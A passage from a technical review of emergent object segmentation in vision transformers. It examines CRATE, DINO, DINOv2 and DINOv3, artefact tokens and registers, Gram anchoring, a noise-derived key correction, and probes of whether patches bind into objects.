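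Yu and colleagues trained CRATE and ordinary vision transformers to classify images, with the same data, number of iterations and optimiser. On VOC12, the small CRATE with 8-pixel patches scored 23.9 in mean IoU, the small ViT scored 14.1, and a DINO-trained ViT of the same size scored 27.0. The base models scored 23.6, 19.2 and 27.3, in the same order. CRATE's lead over the supervised ViT shrinks from 9.8 points to 4.4 at the larger size because the ViT's score rises while CRATE's stays about the same.

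They then swapped the two new components in and out of the small model, which is the cleanest architectural test available.

| S/8 network trained with labels | Mean IoU on VOC12 (%) | Box AP50 on COCO with MaskCut (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT | 14.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT with CRATE's sparsifying step | 18.4 | 0.1 |
| ViT with CRATE's attention | 22.0 | 0.2 |
| CRATE | 23.9 | 2.1 |

Replacing the attention alone provides 7.9 of the 9.8 points on VOC12. On COCO, where MaskCut searches for objects using patch similarities, neither component has much effect by itself. The COCO scores are so low that the small differences between the first three rows are not meaningful, and the paper's main results list 2.9 rather than 2.1 for the same CRATE model. DINO's ViT-S/8 scores 5.0 on COCO.

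The attention swap also reduces the number of parameters, since one matrix replaces three. A smaller attention layer seems unlikely to produce better masks by itself, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

Yu and colleagues also describe four hand-picked attention heads in which the class token attended to the legs, body, face or ears of different animals. A head that responds to legs on any animal picks out a category of part, but that would not help to decide which of two horses a leg belongs to.

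### Why the same DINO network scores 27.0 and 44.7

On the VOC12 validation set, Caron and colleagues reported a Jaccard index of 44.7 for DINO's ViT-S/8, while Yu and colleagues reported 27.0. The main difference is probably how they set the threshold. Caron and colleagues kept a fixed share of the attention mass, while Yu and colleagues describe keeping the top 60% of the entries, which gives a mask covering 60% of the image however concentrated the attention is.

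Masks this large lower the maximum possible score. If an object fills 22% of an image and the network ranks all its patches above the background, the mask contains the whole object, but its Jaccard index is only 0.22/0.60, or 37%. A mask of the same size placed at random would cover 60% of the object and score about 19%. For an object of this size, a perfect ranking therefore scores only 18 points higher than a random one, and the supervised ViT-B/8's 19.2 is about what a random mask would score.

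The choice of head may also differ, since Yu and colleagues took the best head for each category in an image and averaged over categories. Readers can compare CRATE's 23.9 with the 27.0 and 14.1 from the same study, but comparing it with 44.7 would make CRATE look far worse than it is.

Even the comparison with 27.0 changes more than one variable. CRATE and the supervised ViTs were trained for 90 epochs on the full ImageNet-21k, which has 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, about eleven times as many images as DINO was trained on. Only the comparison between CRATE and the supervised ViTs keeps the training fixed.

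### The crop explanation

A popular account of the effect credits DINO's crops, because what they have in common is usually the main object.

In the appendix of the DINO paper, removing only the small crops lowers the mask score from 45.9 to 45.1. The gap between DINO and supervised training is 18.6 points, so the small crops are clearly not the main cause.

This test doesn't rule out a weaker version of the account, because DINO without small crops still matches two larger crops of each photograph. But MAE and BEiT don't match crops, and their best heads do about as well as DINO's in the comparison by Walmer and colleagues. CRATE is another counterexample, because its training used centre crops and random mirroring but didn't match views. Crop matching may be one way to produce attention to objects, but it isn't the only way.

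It could still explain how attention is distributed in a DINO-like network. Nozawa and colleagues tested a related idea by changing the loss. They trained a ViT-L/16 with registers on ImageNet, using DINOv2's losses, but shifted a tenth of the weight on the class-token loss to two new terms that both start from a random box in the photograph.

1. For the first term, the teacher receives only the contents of the box. The student receives the whole photograph, but keeps only the last-layer heads that attend most strongly inside the box.
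2. For the second term, the teacher receives the photograph with the box blanked out, and the student keeps the heads that attend most strongly outside it.

The boxes are random, so neither term contains information about where the objects are. Nozawa and colleagues then averaged the heads' attention maps, marked every patch above the mean as foreground, and compared the result with annotated masks, treating all objects in an image as one region. Either term alone changed the mean IoU by less than 0.3 points. Together they raised it from 58.1 to 60.7 on VOC12 and from 63.7 to 67.3 on a set of ImageNet photographs with masks.

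The new loss terms changed the attention maps more than the scores. With the standard loss, most heads concentrated on the middle of the image when averaged over the ImageNet validation set. With the new terms, different heads covered different regions, and classification became slightly worse. So the way training relates crops to regions affects where heads attend. However, the heads specialise by position, and one that attends mostly to the upper left of every photograph is useful for finding several things in a scene but doesn't track any particular object.

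### The centred-photograph explanation

The effect may come from the training data. ImageNet photographs mostly show one object near the centre, so random crops of the same photograph usually overlap on that object. A network that learns what the crops share will therefore learn about objects, even without help from its architecture. Walmer and colleagues cite photographers' tendency to centre their subjects to explain why DINO's average attention maps are centred blobs.

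The blobs are weak evidence for it. The objects in these photographs are in the centre, so heads that follow objects would attend to the centre whatever had caused them to follow objects.

The best test so far comes from the CutLER experiments, where mask AP50 fell by only 1.4 points when the less object-centred YFCC photographs replaced ImageNet. If centred subjects were essential, the fall should have been much larger. However, the experiment used patch similarities and a trained detector, so it didn't measure the effect on the class token's attention. YFCC photographs were also taken by people, who tend to aim their cameras at objects. Unframed footage from a head-mounted camera would be a stricter test if the network and the loss stayed the same.

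For now the centred-photograph account is plausible, especially for the attention maps, and largely untested.

### The label explanation

On the third account, self-supervision mainly preserves the effect rather than creating it. A classifier is trained only to output the category, so its late layers can discard the layout, while a self-supervised network has no category to predict and keeps the layout through its last layer.

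The layer-by-layer results support this fairly well. The supervised network attends to the foreground in its early and middle layers, and its patch features are best for tracking at layer 8. But the account predicts that labels cause the loss, and there are several exceptions. CRATE keeps much of the effect despite being trained with labels, as does CLIP with large patches, which is trained with captions. *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers* improved a supervised network's masks by adding a penalty for scattered attention. It also cites work in which a transformer developed similar maps through "shape distillation", which is not self-supervised either.

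Training with labels can therefore still produce good late maps, but it doesn't seem to prevent an ordinary vision transformer with 16-pixel or smaller patches from losing them. None of the comparisons above isolates the role of the label, which would require keeping DINO's crops, distortions and training length and replacing only the teacher's output with a category. They also don't isolate the choice between image-level and patch-level losses, which matters more for DINO's successors.

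### What the theories assume

In 2022, *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers* stated that it was still unclear why some training methods produce compact attention maps and others don't. Mathematical work has since partly explained the difference, under strong assumptions.

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) give the fuller theory behind CRATE in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*. They argue that a good representation should turn the tokens into a mixture of low-dimensional Gaussian distributions, each on its own subspace, and that the subspaces should have clearly different directions. Under that assumption, attention is an approximate step towards better compression. This explains what a CRATE layer does once it has its subspaces. The subspaces come from training, and the derivation doesn't imply that one of them will correspond to dogs, fur or one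 particular dog. It also doesn't explain why DINO works in an ordinary transformer, where the query, key and value matrices are separate.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* studies training itself, following gradient descent in a transformer with a single attention layer. The training images are artificial and combine a dominant global feature with much weaker local ones. On these images, contrastive training learns mainly the dominant feature, while masked reconstruction learns both kinds. If the dominant feature of a photograph is its main object, contrastive training would produce the shared foreground map that researchers see in DINO and MoCo v3. This condition restates the centred-photograph explanation as an assumption about the data.

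## Tests on newer models: why DINOv2 and DINOv3 fall behind DINO, and what restores the effect

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are larger successors to DINO that add a patch-level loss, and their patch features are better for most purposes. In the DINOv3 report, Siméoni and colleagues trained a single linear layer on frozen patch features to label every pixel of ADE20k, a set of scenes with 150 categories. The largest DINOv2 reached a mean IoU of 49.5%, and the largest DINOv3 reached 55.9%. DINOv3 also scored 71.1 in the DAVIS-2017 tracking test at the lowest of three resolutions, compared with 62.3 for DINO's ViT-B/16 in the original DINO paper.

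The newer models are often worse at locating objects without supervision. Lin and colleagues ran TokenCut on the last-layer keys of the base-sized models and measured a CorLoc on VOC07 of 68.7% for DINO, 47.7% for DINOv2 and 42.5% for DINOv3. Gonzalez and colleagues had the same problem while developing DADO, their depth-based method, and returned to the original DINO after trying DINOv2 with and without registers.

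A trained layer can learn which parts of a feature vector are useful and ignore the rest. TokenCut instead compares vectors by cosine similarity, which gives every direction equal weight. DINOv2 and DINOv3 may therefore contain the same information about objects as DINO, but with something else in their features obscuring it.

### Artefact tokens and registers

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of DINOv2's poor results in LOST. They measured the norm, or length, of each patch token at the network's output. In the largest DINOv2, most norms were between 0 and 100, but 2.37% of the tokens had norms above 150, which is about six tokens on a grid of 16 by 16 patches. DINO had no such group.

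These artefact tokens mostly appear in uniform areas such as an empty background. The patches that will become artefacts are already very similar to their four neighbours before the first attention layer. In the 40-layer DINOv2, the artefacts begin to stand out around layer 15, and they appear only after about a third of training.

To find out what the tokens store, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens.

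| Probe accuracy (%) | Ordinary patch | Artefact token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7 | 22.8 | not tested |
| ImageNet category | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |

An artefact token from a patch of empty sky can identify an aircraft elsewhere in the image almost as well as the class token can, but it holds less information about its own location and pixels than an ordinary patch token does. Darcet and colleagues infer that large networks learn which patches are redundant and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

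This could easily cause errors in LOST, which starts from the patch with the fewest links. A sky token that no longer describes the sky may have few links to its neighbours, which makes it a likely seed.

Registers give the network somewhere else to store this information. A register is an extra input token that has a learned starting value and doesn't correspond to any image patch. It takes part in attention like any other token, and the network discards it after the last layer. Darcet and colleagues trained networks with four registers, which added less than 2% to the computation. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts, and the high norms moved from the patches to the registers. The information moved too, as a probe on a single register identified 71.1% of the aircraft, close to the 73.3% for artefact tokens in a matching network without registers.

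With registers, LOST's CorLoc for a DINOv2 ViT-L rose from 35.3% to 55.4% on VOC07, from 40.2% to 60.0% on VOC12 and from 26.9% to 42.0% on COCO20K. On VOC07, that closes about three quarters of the gap to DINO, which scores 61.9%. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because Darcet and colleagues also shifted the patch similarities by a manually chosen amount, which changes the patches that LOST links. A supervised DeiT-III network improved from 11.7% to 27.1% on VOC07, but OpenCLIP fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. For OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues used the value vectors, where the artefacts hardly show even without registers.

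### The 2026 reassessment

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated these experiments on more networks and found that the original study had treated high attention and high norm as the same thing. In the largest DINOv2 model, patches with extreme attention weights also have extreme norms. But in DINOv2-L, some patches with ordinary norms receive very high attention from the class token, so a clean norm map does not guarantee a clean attention map.

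Darcet and colleagues found artefact tokens only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes. Size does not fully explain them, because Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in small networks from other families, including DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B. OpenCLIP-B has at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, while DINO, DINOv2-S and DINOv2-B have none. Registers remove the artefacts from DINOv2's maps, but what causes them remains unknown.

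The reassessment supports the idea that artefact tokens store information about the whole image. In DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, a high-norm token predicts the ImageNet category about 10 percentage points more accurately than an ordinary patch. The evidence that artefact tokens lose information about their own position is less consistent. In the largest DINOv2, the position probe's accuracy falls from 45.5% on ordinary patches to 7.6% on high-norm ones, but in OpenCLIP-B it rises slightly, from 6.8% to 8.2%.

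In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) conclude instead that high-norm tokens mainly carry background texture. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. However, they studied layer 8 of DINOv2-S and selected the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms. According to the reassessment, DINOv2-S has no artefact tokens, so these were probably ordinary patches with slightly longer vectors. Their evidence about registers is also hard to interpret. Deleting the five most active register features reduced the similarity between the network's original and altered representations by 48%, but deleting the five least active reduced it by 47%, so the effect seems to have little to do with what the features represent.

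If DINOv2-S and DINOv2-B have no artefact tokens, such tokens can't explain why both models do badly at object discovery. Lin and colleagues' results fit this. With registers, TokenCut's score on VOC07 rises from 46.4% to 58.9% for DINOv2-L, but only from 47.7% to 49.0% for DINOv2-B and from 40.7% to 43.3% for DINOv2-S. All DINOv3 models have registers, but their keys still give poor results.

### Gram anchoring in DINOv3

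Siméoni and colleagues encountered another problem while training their 6.7-billion-parameter network, usually called the 7B model. Its classification accuracy kept improving, but segmentation with a linear layer peaked at around 200,000 training steps and later fell below its early level. Patches were becoming similar to unrelated parts of the image, and all of them were moving closer to the class token. Artefact tokens were not the cause, since the patch norms stayed stable.

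Gram anchoring adds a loss that restores the earlier similarities. Let the rows of $X_S$ be the student's patch features, scaled to length 1, and let $X_G$ hold the features that an earlier checkpoint gives for the same image. The loss is

$$\lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top}\rVert_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two Gram matrices. Suppose a dog patch and a lawn patch have a similarity of 0.2 in the earlier network and 0.9 in the student. The pair appears twice in the matrix, so it adds 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 to the loss. The features themselves can still change. Rotating all of them together, for example, leaves every similarity the same and adds nothing to the loss.

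The team introduced this loss after a million steps, and the patch features recovered quickly. In one comparison, mean IoU on ADE20k rose from 50.3% to 53.6%, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (88.2% to 88.0%). Running the earlier checkpoint on images of twice the resolution, then shrinking its feature map to the student's size, raised the ADE20k score to 55.7%. A checkpoint from a million steps worked less well because its patch similarities had already deteriorated.

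With TokenCut, the finished 7B DINOv3 model scored 66.1% on VOC07, 69.5% on VOC12 and 55.1% on COCO20K. The largest DINOv2, with registers, scored 55.6%, 60.4% and 45.4%, and DINO's ViT-B/16 scored 60.1%, 64.4% and 50.5%. DINOv3 beats DINO in this comparison, but Siméoni and colleagues used output features for every model, and DINO does better with keys. In the original TokenCut results, which used keys, DINO's small ViT-S/16 scored about 3 to 4 points higher than DINOv3 on all three sets.

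These scores don't show how much Gram anchoring helped, either. The report doesn't give object-discovery results for the same network before and after anchoring, and the 7B model also differs from DINO in size and training data.

### A pattern in white noise

Lin and colleagues looked for a problem that affects every patch rather than a few. They used a test image of white noise, in which every pixel's colour values are random and independent of one another. Nothing in such an image makes neighbouring patches alike, so any smooth pattern across the patches must come from the network.

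They take the last-layer keys, subtract their mean, and find the directions along which the keys vary most. Each patch has a coefficient $c_a$ along a given direction, and laying these out on the patch grid gives a map. Moran's $I$ measures whether neighbouring values in the map are similar:

$$I = \frac{N}{W}\,\frac{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,c_a c_b}{\sum_a c_a^2}.$$

$N$ is the number of patches, $w_{ab}$ is 1 if patches $a$ and $b$ share an edge and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of all $w_{ab}$. For four patches in a row with coefficients 1, 1, −1 and −1, $I$ is 0.33. If the coefficients alternate as 1, −1, 1 and −1, $I$ is −1. In a large map without a pattern, $I$ is close to 0.

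With 16-pixel patches, the noise image has 784 patches, and a direction counts as patterned if $I$ is above about 0.11. Lin and colleagues keep directions in order of decreasing variance until one fails this test. They call the space these directions span the pareidolic subspace, after pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in random shapes such as clouds. The comparison is rather loose, since the pattern in the network's keys stays much the same whatever the image shows and isn't an object mistakenly detected in the noise.

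The subspace has 62 of the 768 directions in DINOv2-B and 13 in DINOv3-B. Lin and colleagues checked how constant the pattern is by measuring the share of the response that recurred across eight noise images. That share was 0.20 in DINO-B, 0.75 in DINOv2-B and 0.96 in DINOv3-B.

The pattern is just as prominent in real photographs. On 500 images from VOC07, the subspace has 8% of the directions but accounts for 53% of the variance of DINOv2-B's keys. In DINOv3-B, 2% of the directions account for 65% of the variance.

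A simplified example shows how the built-in pattern can cause errors in TokenCut. Suppose each key has a squared length of 100, with 65 from the pattern and 35 from the patch's content. Two dog patches have identical content but lie where the pattern has opposite signs, so their cosine similarity is (35 − 65)/100 = −0.30. A dog patch and a lawn patch have unrelated content but lie where the pattern is the same, so their similarity is 65/100 = 0.65. With a threshold of 0.2, TokenCut links the dog to the lawn but doesn't link the two dog patches. If the pattern's squared length falls from 65 to 1, the similarities become (35 − 1)/36 = 0.94 and 1/36 = 0.03, and TokenCut links only the two dog patches.

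In 34% to 58% of VOC07 photographs, depending on the DINOv2 or DINOv3 model, TokenCut misses the object and draws a box that runs along two image borders and covers at least 40% of the picture. When Lin and colleagues ran TokenCut on 50 new noise images, DINOv3-B produced the same box every time, while DINO-B's boxes varied with the noise.

### Turning the pattern down

To test whether the subspace causes the errors, Lin and colleagues multiplied the keys' coordinates along it by a factor between 0 and 4. Reducing the factor below 1 steadily improved object discovery in both DINOv2-B and DINOv3-B, with most of the gain coming by 0.5. Increasing it above 1 made the results worse. This is good evidence of a causal effect, because the network, the images and the algorithm all stayed the same.

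Their correction chooses the factor for each direction from a single noise image. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$ of the subspace, and $m$ is the median variance of the remaining directions, the factor is

$$\alpha_j = \sqrt{m/\lambda_j}.$$

A direction with 100 times the median variance is multiplied by 0.1. The same factors then apply to every photograph, and the correction needs no labels or further training.

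| TokenCut on last-layer keys (%) | DINO-B | DINOv2-B | DINOv2-B corrected | DINOv3-B | DINOv3-B corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07, CorLoc | 68.7 | 47.7 | 65.4 | 42.5 | 68.1 |
| VOC12, CorLoc | 72.3 | 53.8 | 69.7 | 47.5 | 73.4 |
| COCO20K, CorLoc | 59.0 | 40.4 | 55.6 | 27.0 | 58.7 |
| DAVIS-2016 video, Jaccard index | 77.6 | 43.7 | 71.1 | 22.9 | 77.0 |

The corrected DINOv3-B roughly matches DINO-B on all four. On ECSSD, the saliency benchmark, the correction raises its best F-score, which combines precision and recall, from 68.1% to 81.9%, still about 5 points below DINO's 86.8%.

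The choice of directions matters. Applying the same factors to random directions left the VOC07 scores at 39.9% for DINOv2-B and 42.6% for DINOv3-B. Removing the main directions of variation in ordinary photographs, instead of those in noise, raised DINOv3-B to 59.1% but lowered DINOv2-B to 30.1%. In photographs, some of the largest variation comes from the objects, so removing it can discard information the algorithm needs.

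Lin and colleagues also tested Object-DINO, which combines heads from several layers and had raised the scores of both newer models in tests by Rawlekar and colleagues. Lin and colleagues started from higher baselines, and the method changed their VOC07 scores by between −5.0 and +6.0 points. For DINOv3, selecting one suitable head can be enough. In the last layer of DINOv3-B, the pattern accounts for 68% to 85% of the squared length of the keys in five heads, but only 36% to 46% in the other seven. Using only the head with the smallest share gave 71.5% on a held-out part of VOC07, compared with 67.8% for all the corrected heads together. In DINOv2, the pattern affects every head, and selecting one doesn't help.

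Lin and colleagues also added DINOv3-B's pattern to the keys of DINO-B. As the pattern's share of the variance approached its level in DINOv3-B, DINO-B's object discovery fell to DINOv3-B's level. The pattern did just as much damage when it was randomly shuffled across the patches, so the harm comes from how much of the variance the directions take up, although the pattern's smoothness is useful for finding them. This experiment is weaker evidence than the rescaling test, because adding that much irrelevant variation to the keys would probably damage any method based on cosine similarity.

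### Which loss keeps the pattern

DINO has the pattern too, but mostly in its earlier layers. Lin and colleagues found that the recurring share of the noise response was high in the early and middle layers of DINO, iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3. By the last layer it had fallen to 0.22 in DINO, averaged over model sizes, but was still 0.68 in iBOT, 0.76 in DINOv2 and 0.95 in DINOv3.

The gap between DINO and iBOT is the most informative, because the two differ mainly in the patch-level loss. Across 24 self-supervised networks, those with only an image-level loss had last-layer values between 0.08 and 0.24, and those with a patch-level loss had values between 0.48 and 0.96. The image-level group had only four networks, and the released models differ in other ways.

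Lin and colleagues therefore trained two ViT-S/16 networks from scratch on 100 ImageNet categories for 100 epochs, using the same images in the same order, with the same distortions and random seed. One network used only DINO's image-level loss, and the other added iBOT's patch-level loss. By epoch 10, the pattern was clearly stronger in the last layer of the network with the patch-level loss, and it stayed stronger until the end of training. That network scored 5.6 points lower on object discovery, despite better classification (69.7% against 66.3% with a nearest-neighbour classifier).

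They then ran the test in reverse, training the released iBOT-S for another 20,000 steps without the patch-level loss. The pattern faded, and object discovery ended up 8.4 points better than in a copy that kept the loss.

Earlier work on the two kinds of loss lacked these controlled comparisons. Their main limitation is that hiding patches is part of the patch-level loss, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the loss itself and how much from training on incomplete images. The differences of 5.6 and 8.4 points are also much smaller than the 26 points between DINO-B and DINOv3-B. More training, more data or other changes in DINOv3 may have strengthened the pattern.

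Lin and colleagues suggest that predicting hidden patches gives a network strong priors about what each patch should contain, and that these priors appear when the image gives no evidence. A simpler possibility is that the network has to keep track of position, because predicting a hidden patch requires information about where it lies relative to the visible ones. DINO's image-level loss does not require the last layer's patches to carry this information.

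### Position in the patch features

In *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026) found that position strongly affected patch features in ordinary photographs. They grouped patch features from many COCO images into 27 clusters by similarity, then looked at where each cluster appeared in the images. When they used MAE's keys as the features, patches from the bottom-left corner of unrelated photographs repeatedly fell into the same cluster.

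Some link between position and content is normal, because photographs usually have sky at the top and ground at the bottom. Yu and colleagues therefore compared how much a patch's position reveals about its cluster with how much it reveals about its hand-drawn label. The keys of MAE, iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which all learn to predict hidden patches, showed a much stronger link than the labels did. The link was much weaker in DINO, whose keys showed it mainly in layers 2 and 3, while DINOv3's keys showed it in every layer. These results agree well with the noise test, although the two studies used different images and measures.

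Position generally affects the output features less than the keys, but DINOv3 is an exception. In DINOv3-L, patches along the top and bottom of an image often fall into "ceiling" and "floor" clusters, regardless of what they show. This is surprising because DINOv3 has no learned position vectors and encodes only the relative positions of patches, though the network may still be able to infer absolute positions from the image borders.

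Across models, layers and types of feature, stronger positional effects went with worse segmentation (correlation −0.59). This doesn't establish a cause, since the models differ in many other ways. Lin and colleagues' comparison with RASA is closer to a causal test. RASA removes the directions from which a linear model can predict a patch's row and column. It raised DINOv3-B's VOC07 score from 42.5% to 56.0%, about half of the gain from Lin and colleagues' own correction. Position may still explain more than half of the problem, because RASA would mostly miss positional patterns that don't vary linearly with row or column, such as a wave that rises and falls several times across the image.

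### Why the DINOv3 scores disagree

Published TokenCut scores for DINOv3 on VOC07 range from 26.0%, the baseline reported by Rawlekar and colleagues, to 68.1% for the corrected keys. In the table below, the 7B score comes from Siméoni and colleagues and the rest from Lin and colleagues.

| DINOv3 features | Small | Base | Large | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer keys | 39.6 | 42.5 | 39.9 | not reported |
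| Output features | 40.7 | 47.5 | 48.6 | 66.1 |
| Corrected keys | 65.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 | not reported |

Using output features instead of keys raises the scores of all three smaller models by 1 to 9 points, but this explains only part of the gap to the 7B model. Image resolution is unlikely to explain much of the rest, because both studies used full-size images, though it could be one reason for Rawlekar and colleagues' lower baseline.

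Model size may matter, but the 7B model also went through Gram anchoring, while the small, base and large models learned from the finished 7B model without that loss. Siméoni and colleagues tried TokenCut thresholds from 0 to 0.4 for each model, so a difference in threshold could contribute too.

Another possible reason is the normalisation step after the last layer. In DINOv3, a few values in each feature vector become extremely large for every patch and image, and Siméoni and colleagues advise applying the final normalisation because it shrinks them. Yu and colleagues found that this step raised DINOv3's clustering score by more than 15 points in both the base and large models, far more than in any other network they tested. Lin and colleagues describe their output features as the tokens after the last block, which could mean that they skipped the normalisation. If so, the smaller models'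 output scores may be too low. Running all four sizes with the same normalisation and thresholds would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### Where the information was

The correction multiplies a fixed set of coordinates by fixed numbers, all chosen before the network processes any photograph, so it can't add information about what the photograph shows. Since it raises DINOv3-B from 42.5% to 68.1%, the keys must already have contained the information that separates the object from its background. Training with a patch-level loss preserved this information but let the built-in pattern outweigh it in the similarities, which hid it from TokenCut.

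This also explains why the same models do so well with trained layers. A linear layer can give the patterned directions less weight, so it doesn't need the correction. When Lin and colleagues trained a linear layer to segment ADE20k using DINOv3-B, it reached 51.7% both with and without the correction.

TokenCut's very low score with a supervised ViT may have a similar explanation, but Lin and colleagues didn't test the correction on supervised networks.

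The pattern also affects the class token's attention. Lin and colleagues drew boxes around the patches that received 60% of its attention, averaged over heads, and got a CorLoc of 14.4% on VOC07 with DINOv2-B. Recomputing the attention with corrected keys raised this to 48.8%. Yet Baxevanakis and colleagues measured 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet for the unmodified DINOv2-B, so a network can recognise objects very well without an attention map that outlines them.

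## Probes and ablations: does the network encode which patches form one object?

TokenCut weights every direction in a patch's feature vector equally, so if a small part of the vector recorded which object the patch belongs to, TokenCut could easily miss it. A probe can find such a part because it learns from annotated examples which directions to use. But learning from annotations also makes a good score harder to interpret, since some of the grouping may come from the annotations rather than the network.

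### A question about two patches

Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether two patches lie on the same object, a question researchers also ask people. The probe received the patches' feature vectors $x$ and $y$ from one layer of a frozen network, usually DINOv2-L. The training pairs came from ADE20K, which has masks for individual objects. Every pairwise probe computes a score and converts it to a probability with $\sigma$, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

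The linear probe is

$$\sigma(Wx + Wy + b).$$

Here $W$ is a single row of weights, so each patch gets one number and the probe adds the two. The sum can't show whether the patches belong to the same object. Suppose patches on one horse get 2 and patches on another get 1. Pairs within a horse add up to 4 or 2, and a mixed pair adds up to 3. Whatever the two numbers are, the mixed sum is halfway between the other two, so no value of $b$ lets the probe accept both kinds of matching pair and reject the mixed one.

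The quadratic probe multiplies the patches instead:

$$\sigma(x^{\top} W_1^{\top} W_2\, y + b).$$

The two matrices project each patch to a shorter vector, and the probe takes the dot product of the two patches' vectors. The matrices are identical except that some rows may have opposite signs, so similarity in some directions can count against a match. If the projection gives 2 for patches on one horse and −2 for patches on the other, the product is 4 within either horse and −4 across them. With $b = -1$, the probabilities of a match are 0.95 and 0.007. A restricted version, the diagonal probe, multiplies each feature only by the same feature of the other patch.

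A pointwise probe classifies each patch separately and then compares the results:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c x + b), \quad q = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c y + b), \quad \text{score} = p^{\top} q.$$

If the classes are categories and both patches get 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", the score is 0.82 whether the image contains one dog or two. Li and colleagues also trained a version whose classes are the individual objects in the image.

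From the middle layers onwards, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate. Its lead over the diagonal probe suggests that the information is spread across many features. Li and colleagues also take its lead over the category probe as evidence that the network encodes more than categories. That comparison is somewhat confounded, because they trained only the pairwise probes to judge whether two patches belong to the same object. They trained the pointwise probes to classify or segment.

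### Accuracy and its baselines

Most pairs of patches in ADE20K lie on different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6% of the time. Probes on each model's best layer reached 90.2% for DINOv2-L, 84.2% for a supervised ViT-L, 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for MAE. The other sizes of DINOv2 scored between 86.7% and 88.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that binding emerges in DINO, CLIP and supervised networks but much less in MAE, although they didn't test the original DINO.

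Simply thresholding the distance between two patches gives 77.2%, which beats both the 72.6% baseline and MAE. The paper calls this the "patch embedding distance", which could mean distance between feature vectors, but its stated purpose is to capture the statistics of the dataset, and that suggests distance in the image.

Li and colleagues also tested cosine similarity as a baseline, training only the constant $b$. This baseline had almost no chance of doing well. Only 27% of pairs match, so training lowers $b$ until the average probability is about 0.27. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, even two identical vectors then barely reach a probability of 0.5, if they reach it at all, and the baseline predicts "different" nearly every time. The printed formula also has a minus sign in front of the cosine, which would make similar patches less likely to match, but this may be a misprint.

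The comparison between networks also has a problem. DINOv2 processed each image whole, at 518 pixels. Li and colleagues gave CLIP the same patch grid by cutting the enlarged image into 224-pixel squares and running each one separately. Patches in different squares therefore never attend to each other, and patches at the same place in two squares get the same position vector. If the supervised network and MAE were also run on separate squares, their scores are probably too low.

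### Three red cars and a boat

In ADE20K, category alone can rule out most pairs of patches from different objects, so Li and colleagues built a harder image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make, and a red boat. They applied the quadratic probe to each layer of DINOv2-L.

In the early layers, the probe linked patches with similar surfaces, including those of the boat and the cars. In the middle layers, it mostly linked patches of the same individual object. In later layers, it increasingly linked patches from all the cars, so the features grouped patches by category.

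A simpler image with two identical cars and a boat showed the same pattern in more detail. Before layer 12 of 24, pairs of patches split between the two cars correctly scored near 0. But pairs within one object scored only about 0.5 in the early layers, so the probe was not yet grouping many patches together. Scores for both kinds of pair rose with depth, and by the final layer many pairs split between the cars scored close to 1.

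Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to tell similar objects apart and later discards it. Two identical patches with the same position vector would have identical outputs in every layer, so only position can distinguish identical cars. In support of this, a linear probe for each patch's coordinates became noticeably less accurate at layer 21.

The same reasoning weakens another of their results. They placed four identical cars in an image and subtracted one car's features from each of the others', patch by patch. The differences formed three clearly separate clusters, one for each remaining car, which they interpret as a low-dimensional code for object identity. But each car is in a different place, so a code for position alone would produce the same clusters.

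They also show a photograph of overlapping deer, similar to the scene with two brown horses. At layer 18, the probe separated the deer and linked disconnected parts of the same deer. This is only one photograph, but it shows that the probe can sometimes handle this case.

### Shuffling the binding component

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues looked for signs of use by comparing the probe's same-object scores in one layer with the attention weights in the next. The correlations in the middle layers were 0.16 and 0.20, so the scores account for only about 3% to 4% of the variation in attention. The appendix describes this comparison on the image with two cars and a boat, so the result may not hold for ordinary photographs.

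They then altered the network's activations at layer 18 of DINOv2-L. Multiplying a patch's vector by the probe's matrix gives what they call its binding component. In one test, they shuffled these components among an image's patches. In another, they used the true object masks to replace each patch's component with the average for its object. They retrained linear segmentation layers after each change and measured mean IoU.

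| Change at layer 18 | Category mIoU (%) | Instance mIoU (%) | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half the components shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All components shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |
| True signal mixed in equally | 44.91 | 36.37 | not measured |
| True signal only | 43.59 | 37.02 | not measured |

Shuffling the component lowers performance on instance segmentation by a fifth and on category segmentation by about a ninth. The larger loss for instances is expected if the component helps separate individual objects, but it clearly carries other information too.

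Li and colleagues don't report a control that swaps a random component of the same size. Swapping any sizeable part of the patch vectors between a dog and a lawn would harm segmentation, and would probably raise the DINO loss too, so it is unclear how much of the damage is specific to binding. Lin and colleagues did include random directions as a control when they corrected the built-in pattern in DINOv2 and DINOv3, which made their result much more convincing.

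Injecting the true signal is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because averaging a component over each object's true mask adds information about the correct segmentation to the features, which almost guarantees some improvement. The gain was only 1.88 points, so either the segmentation layer couldn't use the component much or the component doesn't identify individual objects very well.

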